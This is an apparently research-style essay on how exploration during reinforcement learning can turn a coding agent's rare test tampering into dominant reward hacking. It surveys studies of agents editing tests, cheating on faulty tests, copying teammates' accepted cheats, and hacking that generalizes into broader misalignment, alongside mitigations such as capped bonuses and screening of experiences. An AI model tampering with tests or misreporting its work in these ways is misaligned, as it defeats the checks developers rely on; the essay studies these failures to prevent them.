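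If a random action in the test file has a 2.5% chance of completing the tampering, and tampering gains the agent an extra 0.4, Sarsa raises the value of opening the file by 0.01. Each time the agent experiences what tampering leads to, it is also rewarded, which reinforces the tampering.

The entropy term may have the largest effect. It favors situations that leave room for error, so it favors breaking the tests. Once the tests always pass, the agent can write any program and still earn a reward of 1. Suppose this gives it 1,000 times as many equally rewarded ways to finish the task. At τ = 0.1, the entropy term then adds 0.1 · ln 1,000, or about 0.69, to the 0.4 that tampering already gains.

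Developers could reverse this by penalizing tampering, but they would have to catch it. If they caught one case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 3 before tampering earned less on average than repairing. The agent might also learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that they catch.

An agent with foresight is a partial exception. To protect its aims, it may keep away from the test file in case a random action leads it to tamper, much as Sarsa keeps away from the cliff. But if it tampers anyway, the algorithm still reinforces the tampering.

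### Avoidance that rests on bad luck

Some avoidance is a mistake that the agent never had a chance to correct. A learner that repeats what went well and drops what went badly will correct its overestimates as it keeps trying those options, but its underestimates remain because it stops trying the options it underrates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. They proposed it to explain why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change, which others usually attribute to character or culture.

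Suppose the coding agent tries a new way of repairing programs that works 80% of the time, compared with 60% for its usual method. The first try has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails and the agent judges the method by that one result, it rates the method at 0 and, without exploration, never uses it again. With ε = 0.1 and four methods to choose from, random action makes the agent retry the method about once in 40 attempts. If the first two retries succeed, the method's average rises to 0.67, and the agent adopts it after about 80 attempts.

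Occasional exploration reduces the bias but doesn't necessarily remove it. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a learner tries an option less often after a bad result instead of dropping it. For example, suppose an option pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. A learner tries it nine more times if the first result is good, but only once more if it is bad. The learner's estimate then averages 0.1 after a good first result and −0.5 after a bad one, or −0.2 overall. Denrell also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule underestimate an option's value under such a sampling policy.

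The same process could explain why an agent rates tampering too low. If its first attempt crashed the test program and earned nothing, it might repair programs honestly from then on only because of that failure. Measured against the reward, underrating tampering is the same kind of error as rejecting the better repair method, and random action would correct both.

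## What experiments show about exploration and reward hacking

No published experiment appears to vary an agent's exploration while holding its early avoidance of a hack fixed, then measure whether the hack comes to dominate its behavior. Some studies vary exploration, but in models that had no known aversion to the hack or even tended toward it. Others vary how often the model hacks at the start and keep exploration the same. These studies support parts of the theory and show how much randomness it takes to have an effect.

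### Experiments that vary exploration

The programming problems that Deng and colleagues used come closest to the coding agent's situation. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the model's program, but never showed the function. The model could write its own version, and the grader accepted a program that passed that version. Deng and colleagues compared runs with 16, 32 or 64 answers per problem, all starting from the same model, and found that more answers could make takeover happen earlier.

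The number of answers also changes the size of each update. When every honest attempt fails, a single success in a group of 64 moves the policy about half as far as one in a group of 16, so quadrupling the number of answers should only double the speed at which a rare hack spreads. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 throughout, which reduces the probability of a single choice from 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1 to about 1 in 500,000.

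Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid puzzles into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. In the puzzle Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but the reward comes from stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single tile. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 didn't change this, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the models write incoherent text. In another puzzle, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.

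These models favored the exploit from the start and rarely tried the intended behavior. They earned about 22 by stepping on and off the tile and would have earned about 50 by completing laps, but they never sampled that behavior. Although the better-rewarded act here is the intended one, the result still bears on the coding agent, because tampering is also a better-rewarded act outside the agent's habits. A lap requires many unusual moves in a row, and token-level randomness should help least with such sequences.

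*POPE* (2026) reports a similar failure on reasoning problems that a 4-billion-parameter model could almost never solve. An entropy bonus, even with a KL penalty, made the model's entropy explode early in training, and it never recovered. Raising the limit on updates to rare tokens, which had kept entropy stable for Mistral, made exploration effectively random. The rare behaviors in this experiment were correct solutions, but a complicated hack would be equally hard to find this way.

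Some exploits need hardly any exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) includes runs whose reward came from the entropy of the model's own tokens. The model collapsed into very short responses at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Writing less is probably so close to ordinary behavior that a model finds it at any of these settings.

Developers already compare temperatures for other purposes. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tried training temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, tracking entropy and accuracy, and all four accuracy scores were highest at 0.85. Counting hacks in such a comparison would take little extra work if the tasks contained a known loophole.

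Developers can also sample more from a model without training it. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers and keep the one that a reward model rates highest. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier result in which, with errors in 25% of the preference labels, performance got worse once N exceeded 16. The model's weights didn't change, so its dispositions can't have changed either. If a grader always preferred tampering, a coding agent that tampers once in 10,000 attempts would hand in tampered work on 0.16% of tasks when N is 16 and about 10% when N is 1,000.

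### Temperature and refusals

Refusing a harmful request is also a kind of avoidance, and it weakens as temperature rises. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines how refusals vary with the random seed and the temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes high temperatures as a particularly hard setting for a model's safeguards. Its method first checks whether the model would refuse if it always chose its most likely token, and samples at a high temperature only if it would not. This works because the model still tends to refuse, even when a high temperature would have produced a different answer. When a model complies with a request it would usually refuse, it has therefore done something it usually avoids, but this doesn't show that its values have changed.

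Raising the sampling temperature can weaken a model's tendency to cheat, just as it can weaken a tendency to refuse. Khalifa and colleagues trained several models to cheat on a number puzzle. One cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely token, and 85.0% of the time at temperature 1. Another cheated about 60% of the time at both settings, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

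### How common the hack is at the start

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the model gave answers of these types 19 times in 174,760, or about once in 9,200, which is close to the coding agent's rate of tampering. None of these types became common in three control runs, each with 300 steps at temperature 1 and 76,800 sampled answers.

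The researchers had to raise the starting rate to produce takeovers. They fine-tuned the model on examples that included 14 types of worthless answer, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They counted a takeover when a type's share of accepted wrong answers rose by at least five percentage points. In the main comparison, this happened in none of 112 cases at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4%. The trend falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, partly because one type usually crowds out the others in a run.

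The best predictor combined the model and the judge. With 256 answers per training step, a type's exposure is

exposure = 256 · (rate at which the model produces it) · (rate at which the judge accepts it)

Exposure is the number of rewarded cases expected per step at the start. In all 12 main runs where a type took hold, the type with the highest exposure did so first. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first type in six of these runs, and the model's production rate alone in two. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for six further runs, in which they seeded only two types, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

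In the main runs, no type with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. With 256 attempts per step, the coding agent's exposure is 0.026, about 75 times lower. If tampering depended on a single choice, a temperature of 1.5 would raise the exposure to about 0.55, and a temperature of 2 would raise it to about 2.6. So exploration could in principle raise the agent's exposure into the range where types took hold, but only with a large increase in randomness. The comparison is rough, because a type needs less exposure to take hold in a longer run, and each visit shifts the policy less at temperature 2.

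These runs also fit the calculation of takeover time, which gives a time proportional to 1/p for small groups of answers and 1/√p for large ones. Lyu and colleagues compared only eight answers at a time, and the time before a type took hold was roughly proportional to 1/exposure. Prime Intellect's times grew more like 1/√p, which also fits the theory.

Problem difficulty also mattered. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, a worthless answer took hold on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. An accepted worthless answer had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems, because fewer of the other answers in its group earned a reward. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Deng and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the order of their problems. Putting easy problems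 first made hacking start earlier, perhaps because it left the hard ones together at the end. The four orders they chose with their simulator delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders.

The starting rate of cheating can affect its final rate as well as its timing. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. More cheating examples generally made cheating start earlier. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three percentages, but the other two leveled off at a lower rate when only 5% of the examples showed cheating. In the simple theory, the starting rate changes only how soon cheating takes over, so something the theory leaves out must have kept the rate lower in these two models, at least for as long as training lasted.

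Once hacking is common, little further exploration is needed for it to take over. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), hacks made up 56% of accepted answers in one model and 61% in another. After each model had sampled 320 answers, those shares had risen to 98% and over 99%. According to the paper, the models differed in more than their starting rates, so comparing them can't show what effect the starting rates had.

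All of these experiments use fine-tuning to raise the initial rate of cheating, which may also remove the model's aversion to it. A model that learns from examples of cheating may come to treat cheating as a normal answer. The results show how fast reward makes an act more frequent when a model already performs it, but not how a model that opposes the act would respond to performing it by accident.

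### Hacks that work only sometimes

So far the coding agent's tampering has always worked. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies hacks that work on some problems and fail on others. It tries to explain why some studies find that a trained model merely inherits its hacking rate from the original model, while others find that training increases it.

Their model was small enough that the researchers could calculate the probability of every possible answer at every step. Its task was to multiply pairs of single-digit numbers, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers to each. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer but kept the number of grader errors fixed. At the start, wrong answers accounted for 12.8% of accepted answers.

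When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. The model used the same parameters for all problems, so each time a wrong answer failed on one problem, it became less likely on the others. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many problems the hack worked on.

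This result suggests that extra exploration could protect the coding agent if tampering usually fails. If the tests are read-only in nine tasks out of ten, most of the tampering that a high temperature produces would earn no reward, and those failures could make the agent less likely to tamper in the tenth task. The failures would provide less protection if the agent can tell in advance which tests it can change, because it could learn to tamper only where tampering works.

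### An experiment that would test the theory

The missing experiment would start with a coding model that tampers at a known, low rate, in an environment where tampering earns more than repairing. Researchers would train copies with different temperatures, entropy coefficients and novelty bonuses, keeping the problems, their order, the learning rate and the number of answers the same, since Deng and colleagues showed that these can change the result. With 256 answers per step, a model that tampers once in 10,000 attempts at temperature 1 should first tamper after about 39 steps on average. At temperature 2, it should tamper in the first step if the choice is simple enough.

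After training, the researchers would test every copy at temperature 1, so that temporary randomness isn't mistaken for a lasting change. They would also train a second set of copies with the same amount of exploration, but discard every case of tampering before the update. If only the first set learned to tamper, training on those cases would be responsible. If both sets did, the cause would more likely be the entropy term's direct effect or learning that generalized from other actions.

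The experiment would also need two models that start with the same low rate of tampering but for different reasons. One might have lost the habit of starting to tamper, while the other could predict what tampering does to the program and prefer not to do it. If, after being rewarded for tampering several times, the second model still rarely tampered but the first did so more often, that would be evidence that values can survive exploration. Jang and colleagues have already shown that models trained to avoid certain high-reward acts can keep reinforcement learning from reinforcing those acts.

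The experiments would need to be repeated many times. In their main test, Deng and colleagues ran each setup ten times because identical setups led to takeover at quite different steps.

### When a hack changes other conduct

Exploration matters more if a reinforced hack also changes how the model behaves elsewhere. The most prominent evidence of this comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who studied reward hacking in environments from the company's production training. Deng and colleagues cite the study as a case of reinforcement learning finding initially rare hacks and quickly amplifying them. Li and colleagues cite its finding that the hacking then generalized into broader misalignment, meaning harmful conduct outside the tasks where the model had learned to cheat.

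*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a follow-up to the study, notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model hints about the hacks in its prompt, and its own experiments also use hints. A hint can make the first attempt much more likely, so neither set of experiments can show how long a model would take to find the hacks by chance. They are better evidence about what happens after a model finds them.

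*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether the spread depends on what the model has read about reward hacking, by fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The fine-tuning did not prevent the broader misalignment. The documents may have changed what the model could repeat about hacking without changing the beliefs it acted on, so the result doesn't settle whether a deeper belief would have helped.

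Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating spread less widely, from their number puzzle to ordinary programming problems, where models wrote programs that merely returned the answers in the visible tests. In all these experiments researchers measured behavior, and a model that cheats on many kinds of task may have acquired a new aim or only a broad habit of doing whatever passes the check. The Anthropic result is stronger evidence of a change in what the model pursues, because the model behaved harmfully even where no check rewarded it, which is harder to explain as a habit of passing checks.

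### How one agent's exploration affects others

An agent can also lose its restraint without exploring or learning from any reward of its own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based mainly on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

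Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round, labeled accepted or rejected. When the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was usually enough, though models differed:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
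|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the shared file was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty file cheated. An agent can therefore abandon a rule without any exploration, after reading a description of what the grader accepts.

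Vaid attributes the copying to agents treating acceptance as permission. When the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real cause. But permission can't fully explain the copying, because an example also shows agents how to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

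None of these experiments changed the models' weights, so they measure a change of behavior in a particular context. Some of that change carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty file, agents cheated 70% of the time if an earlier file had shown them an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if that file had been empty. A fresh agent given only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32%. The cheating therefore seems to have depended mostly on what was in the agent's context, not on a lasting change in what the model pursues. The results also suggest that the original restraint was weak in most of these models, since one line in a file could overcome it.

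Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. The other agents saw only the code of six neighbors, without labels. Among those with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

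The relevant risk in a group like this is that at least one agent cheats. If each of 256 agents tampers once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one does so in a given round is about 2.5%, and over 100 rounds it is about 92%. If a higher temperature raises each agent's rate to 1 in 100, the chance is already 92% in the first round. Once an accepted case of tampering is in the shared record, the other agents can copy it at their usual temperature and no longer need a random action to reach the avoided act.

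Training on the group's work could then make the change last. In the earlier calculations, an agent that tampers once in 10,000 attempts is rarely rewarded for it, so its habit of not tampering lasts a long time. If it copies a teammate that tampers, it may collect many such rewards within a few rounds. Vaid's experiments didn't include training, but the calculations of takeover time suggest that training on copied tampering would remove most of the delay. An agent that refuses to copy, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, would still be protected unless it shared its weights with agents that tampered.

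## Limiting or filtering exploration, and what it costs

The coding agent would tamper less if its developers made it explore less, but a model that explores too little stops improving. When training compares 16 answers to the same problem, the model learns nothing if all 16 get the same reward. A model that is nearly certain of every token writes almost the same answer each time, so its answers tend to succeed or fail together. The small model that Huang and colleagues trained on mathematics became this certain early in training. When a preference model graded its answers on a continuous scale, its confidence rose more slowly, and the probability of its top token reached about 0.88. Huang and colleagues suggest that all-or-nothing rewards push a model to settle on a single line of reasoning.

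A model's confidence can also stop indicating whether its answers are correct. Dai and colleagues found that early in ordinary training, their model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap had disappeared by the end. The gap remained when they trained with their curiosity bonus.

### What restored exploration gains

Several recent methods restore exploration or keep it steady. Dai and colleagues reward surprising answers, Hu and colleagues reward answers that differ from one another, and Huang and colleagues apply an entropy term only to likely tokens. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps entropy steady in agents that need 30 or more turns to finish a task. One of its tests is ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. Scores are percentages of problems or tasks solved.

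| Method | Test and model size | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity bonus (Dai and colleagues) | Four mathematics tests, 4 billion | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Diversity bonus (Hu and colleagues) | Six mathematics tests, 7 billion | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Entropy over likely tokens (Huang and colleagues) | Countdown, 1.5 billion | 64.1 | 67.0 |
| Entropy over likely tokens (Huang and colleagues) | Competition mathematics, 7 billion | 73.5 | 74.3 |
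| Steadied entropy, PPO (Xu and colleagues) | ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 38.4 | 96.8 |
| Steadied entropy, GRPO (Xu and colleagues) | ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 81.6 | 83.8 |

Most of these gains are between 1 and 3 points. Ordinary training had already raised Dai and colleagues' model from 9.2% to 48.2%, so the bonus added little by comparison. The 58-point gain on ScienceWorld was measured against a PPO baseline whose entropy swung widely while its reward stopped rising. GRPO reached 81.6% on the same tasks on its own, so the gain mainly reflects how badly PPO had done. When Xu and colleagues added their method to PPO on a set of simulated household tasks, one of two success measures fell from 95.8% to 85.4%.

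Exploration helps more when a model gets many attempts. Within 32 attempts, Hu and colleagues' model solved 15 of 30 problems (50%) from a 2025 mathematics competition, two more than a rival method that maintains entropy (43.3%).

Developers who gave up the extra exploration would therefore usually lose a few points on tests like these, and occasionally much more. None of these comparisons counted hacks, and Huang and colleagues explicitly left reward hacking out of their study.

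### Reducing exploration over time

Dai and colleagues tried four schedules for the weight of their curiosity bonus. A constant weight gave an average score of 48.2%, the same as no bonus. Reducing the weight linearly gave 48.7%, and reducing it along a cosine curve gave 49.7%. The best schedule, at 50.6%, kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

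Removing exploration protects the agent's habits from then on but doesn't reverse earlier changes. Suppose developers run and train the coding agent at temperature 2 for its first 500 steps and then return to temperature 1. By the formula for takeover time, those 500 steps raise its underlying tampering rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,600. Tampering then takes over after about 6,600 more steps, compared with 25,000 if the temperature had been 1 throughout. If the developers wait much longer than 1,000 steps before lowering the temperature, tampering will already have taken over.

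The schedule that worked best for mathematics also puts most exploration at the start of training, when an agent is least able to foresee how an experience would change it. An agent that could learn to foresee and avoid tampering would be safer exploring less at first and more later.

Developers can also tie exploration to success, as Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, propose. They divide the agent's average reward by the highest it could earn, which gives a number g between 0 and 1. With K actions to choose from, every action then keeps a probability of at least

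p_min = e^δ / (e^δ + K − 1), where δ = δ₀ + (δ₁ − δ₀) · g

The negative number δ₀ sets this minimum for an agent with no success, and δ₁, also negative, sets it for one with full success. On simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, the method generally sped up learning and matched or beat strong baselines in final performance.

Guaranteeing every action a minimum probability is a problem for an agent that needs to avoid one of them. Yan and colleagues set δ₁ to about −15. If δ₀ is −5 and there are two actions, an unsuccessful coding agent has to tamper at least once in about 150 attempts. The minimum stays above the agent's natural rate of 1 in 10,000 until it earns 42% of the possible reward. Successful tampering also counts toward g. If tampering took over, g would approach 1 and the minimum for honest repairs would fall to about 1 in 3.3 million. Exploration would then almost stop when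 it might have led the agent back to honesty. Yan and colleagues measure success only by rewards for the task's real goal, which would help if the developers could tell real repairs from tampering.

Developers could also reduce exploration only in risky parts of a task, such as while the test file is open. Xu and colleagues tried something similar by weighting the entropy term more heavily in early turns than in later ones. Entropy hardly changed in either the early or the later turns, because the same parameters control the model's behavior in every turn. To make the agent more cautious around the test file, developers would probably have to limit its sampling there instead of adjusting the objective.

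Xu and colleagues' own solution penalizes each token whose entropy H falls outside a range around H̄, the model's average over all earlier training steps:

penalty = max(0, κ_l · H̄ − H) + max(0, H − κ_r · H̄)

Here κ_l and κ_r set the lower and upper ends of the range. Keeping entropy within this range steadies training, but the lower end discourages firm avoidance. In the successful run, entropy fell from 1.2 to 0.3, so H̄ stayed above 0.3. The honest agent's choice between repairing and tampering has an entropy of 0.001. If κ_l were 0.5, that entropy would be far below the permitted range, and the penalty would push the agent toward tampering.

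### Limiting bonuses and entropy terms

Dai and colleagues limit their bonus to a fraction of the task reward. If r is the task reward and B the curiosity signal, the total is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B)

where α scales the signal, κ sets the cap and ω is the weight that declines during training. Suppose κ is 5 and ω is 1. A program that fails the tests and earns 0 gets no bonus, however unusual it is, and one that passes gets at most 0.2. Where wrong answers earn a negative reward, the cap also prevents novelty from turning a penalty into a gain.

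The cap gives good protection to an agent that compares estimates. If it rates tampering at 0.2 and repairing at 0.6, a bonus of at most 0.2 can't close the gap. For an agent whose avoidance is only a habit, the cap reduces the effect of the first visit. After that visit, the probability of tampering is 1.5 in 10,000 with no bonus, about 1.8 in 10,000 with the capped bonus, and 4 in 10,000 with an uncapped bonus of 1.

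Hu and colleagues also cap their diversity bonus, reduce it over time, and give it only to correct answers. Giving it to every answer worked much worse, even with a length penalty. Their final method also raised the mathematics scores of three other models by 1.5 to 1.7 points. Limiting the bonus to correct answers stops a model from giving up correctness for variety, but tampering that passes the tests still receives both the full reward and the bonus.

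An entropy term can also be limited to a small set of likely tokens, as Huang and colleagues do. One version of their method uses the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 99%, and another always uses the two most likely tokens. They rescale the probabilities within the set to add up to 1, calculate the entropy, and multiply it by ln(vocabulary size)/ln(set size) to keep it on the usual scale.

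The 99% version beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, which covered three tasks and two model sizes. An ordinary entropy term lowered the score in four of the six. Widening the set to 99.9% reduced accuracy on Countdown from 67.0% to 65.7%, which suggests that including even a little of the tail is harmful.

The two versions scored about equally well, so a developer who compared only test scores would have little reason to prefer either. But they would affect the honest coding agent very differently. In the 99% version, repairing fills the set by itself, as it does under top-p sampling. A set with one member has no entropy, so the term doesn't push the agent toward tampering. The two-token version must include a second option. If that option is tampering and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the multiplier is ln 150,000/ln 2, so the push toward tampering is about 17 times as strong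 as under an ordinary entropy term with the same coefficient.

Even the 99% version doesn't prevent tampering. Huang and colleagues sample from the full distribution during training, so the agent would still tamper once in 10,000 attempts, and training would reinforce it. Once the probability of tampering passed 1%, the set would include tampering and the entropy term would raise its probability further.

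Developers can also replace the entropy term with Clip-Higher, the raised limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. *Magistral* reports a slightly higher limit for the smaller of Mistral's two models (30%) than for the larger one. The smaller model began reinforcement learning with much lower entropy. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a limit of 28% kept answers diverse, but late in training entropy rose too far.

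Clip-Higher has no effect until the agent first tampers, but then it lets the probability of tampering rise faster. Suppose one token decides whether the agent tampers, every update includes a rewarded case of tampering, and no update raises the token's probability by more than the clipping limit, which is a percentage of its current value. Raising that probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half then takes at least 47 updates with the usual limit of 20%, 35 with a limit of 28%, and 33 with a limit of 30%.

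### Preserving the agent's early dispositions

Using a KL penalty to anchor the agent to a well-disposed reference policy directly protects early habits, but the Mistral team found that such a penalty mainly hindered training. Huang et al. and Hu et al. also trained without one.

An anchor to the reference policy holds back useful discoveries as well as hacks. Suppose a new repair method would earn 0.9, and the reference policy uses it once in 10,000 attempts, as often as it tampers. A KL penalty discourages both equally. Because tampering earns 0.1 more, the optimal policy tampers more often than it uses the new method, whatever the penalty's coefficient.

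Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four small grid games, using a penalty on differences in how often two policies visit each situation. In each game they compared a safe policy, a reward-hacking policy, and an "oracle" policy trained on the reward the developers intended, to see whether any penalty strength would rank the oracle policy highest.

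For policies that chose actions by softmax, a suitable penalty strength existed in all ten training runs of one game and in none of the runs of the other three. For policies that nearly always took their preferred action, one existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the game and on how the researchers measured the difference. The researchers ranked finished policies and did not train agents with the penalty, but a penalty that ranks another policy above the oracle policy cannot make the oracle policy the best one.

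Developers could instead make the hack unavailable early in training, as Turner proposes for the reward button. For the coding agent, they could make the tests read-only at first. This would do little harm to the agent's capabilities, since it could still read the tests and practice repairs.

The same experiments show that good habits formed in a safe environment may not survive once the hack becomes available. In the grid games, every agent first trained in a version without the hack. When the researchers made it available, the ordinary learning algorithm found it and learned to use it, although it started from the same pretrained networks and stored experience as the protected agents. This result doesn't refute Turner's proposal, which depends on the agent using its head start to learn what the reward would do to it. These agents chose actions by estimated reward and had no way to predict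 changes in their own aims.

### Asking for help

Some mistakes do too much damage for an agent to learn by making them. Plaut illustrates this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two unlabeled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by choosing one, and it can't reverse that choice. Plaut proposes that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask a human mentor or take a safe fallback action.

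Plaut and collaborators prove that an agent with a mentor can do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one situation applies to similar ones. An agent without a mentor can try its usual policy in fairly familiar situations and otherwise take a safe action that earns no reward. This also works in theory if each new situation is drawn independently from the same distribution and rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar.

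Recognizing an unfamiliar situation is harder in practice. Plaut's group used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let agents hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Asking whenever the most likely action had a low probability helped somewhat, as did asking at random moments. More elaborate ways of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Asking at random moments worked only because running to the wall before asking did no harm.

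An agent that asks its mentor only when it is unsure would not ask before tampering. The honest coding agent is 99.99% sure that it should repair the program, and it tampers when a random draw overrides that choice. To prevent this, it would have to ask whenever it draws an action it rarely chooses. This would take little of the mentor's time for a single choice, but a long program contains many harmless tokens that are just as unlikely, and the agent would have to ask about those too.

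Confidence is also an imperfect guide to correctness. Plaut's group tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that, in models fine-tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer did not match how often it was right. Correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. But in Dai and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually removed the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A developer who wants an agent to ask for help when it is likely to be wrong may have to preserve that difference during training.

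Simple instructions can make agents safer. Plaut's group gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving tools and had another model grade the results from 0 to 3. Telling the models to quit when they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The study did not test a general safety prompt without the option to quit, so the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful rather than the option to quit.

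An agent that wants to avoid tampering could supplement its foresight by asking a mentor for help instead of experimenting. Asking for help gives little protection against an agent with bad aims, because, as Plaut notes, such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking.

### Screening what the agent learns from

Even when exploration makes the agent tamper, it doesn't have to learn from the result. Opryshko and colleagues let an agent explore as usual but screen each experience before training uses it. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), works with algorithms that train on a store of past steps. Each step records a state, an action, its reward and the next state. Besides its value function, the agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. The screening works like this:

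1. The agent takes an action and compares the reward with the prediction. If the two are close, it stores the step and trains normally.
2. If they differ by more than a set amount, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent. One trains on the stored steps alone. The other trains for equally long on the stored steps plus the new one.
3. The algorithm runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
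4. If the copy that learned from the new step scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the step. Otherwise, it discards the step and starts a new episode.

Each run of n steps gets the score

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ · R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) · R̂(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n · Q(s_n, a_n)

where R̂ is the reward model's prediction and Q is the value function's estimate for the action that follows. In most of the grid games, each copy trained for 5,000 updates or more, and the score was an average over at least 20 runs of 30 steps.

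Suppose the coding agent predicts a reward of 0.2 for tampering and 0.6 for repairing, and a random action makes it tamper. It receives a reward of 1, much more than it predicted, so the algorithm trains two copies of the agent, one with this step and one without it. The copy trained on the step starts to tamper, and the current reward model scores it at 0.2. The other copy keeps repairing and scores 0.6. Because the first copy scores lower, the algorithm discards the step, and the agent's estimates don't change.

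The result resembles Byrnes's deliberate incomplete exploration, except that the agent may enter the situation and doesn't need foresight, because the developers' algorithm predicts the change. Screening could also help an agent that has foresight. Such an agent may choose not to tamper but do so anyway through a random action, and without screening, training would reinforce the tampering.

The forecast needs to be long. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. One update barely changes what the agent does, and by the time its behavior changes, its value function and reward model already favor the hack. Replacing the reward for suspicious steps with a penalty worked less well than discarding those steps. The penalties stayed in the store and kept the copies from learning the hack, so later comparisons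 could no longer detect it.

### What the screen guarantees

A policy's true value is the total reward it would earn under the reward function the developers intended. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of the policy's true value, the method rejects any step that would lower the forecast policy's true value by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The factor is 2 because one copy's score may be too high by ε while the other's is too low by ε.

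If tampering is worth nothing to the developers, learning to tamper lowers the coding agent's true value by 0.6. The guarantee covers this case if the scores are accurate to within 0.3.

Longer tasks are more demanding. If ε_R is the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q the largest in the value function, then

ε ≤ (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γ^n · ε_Q

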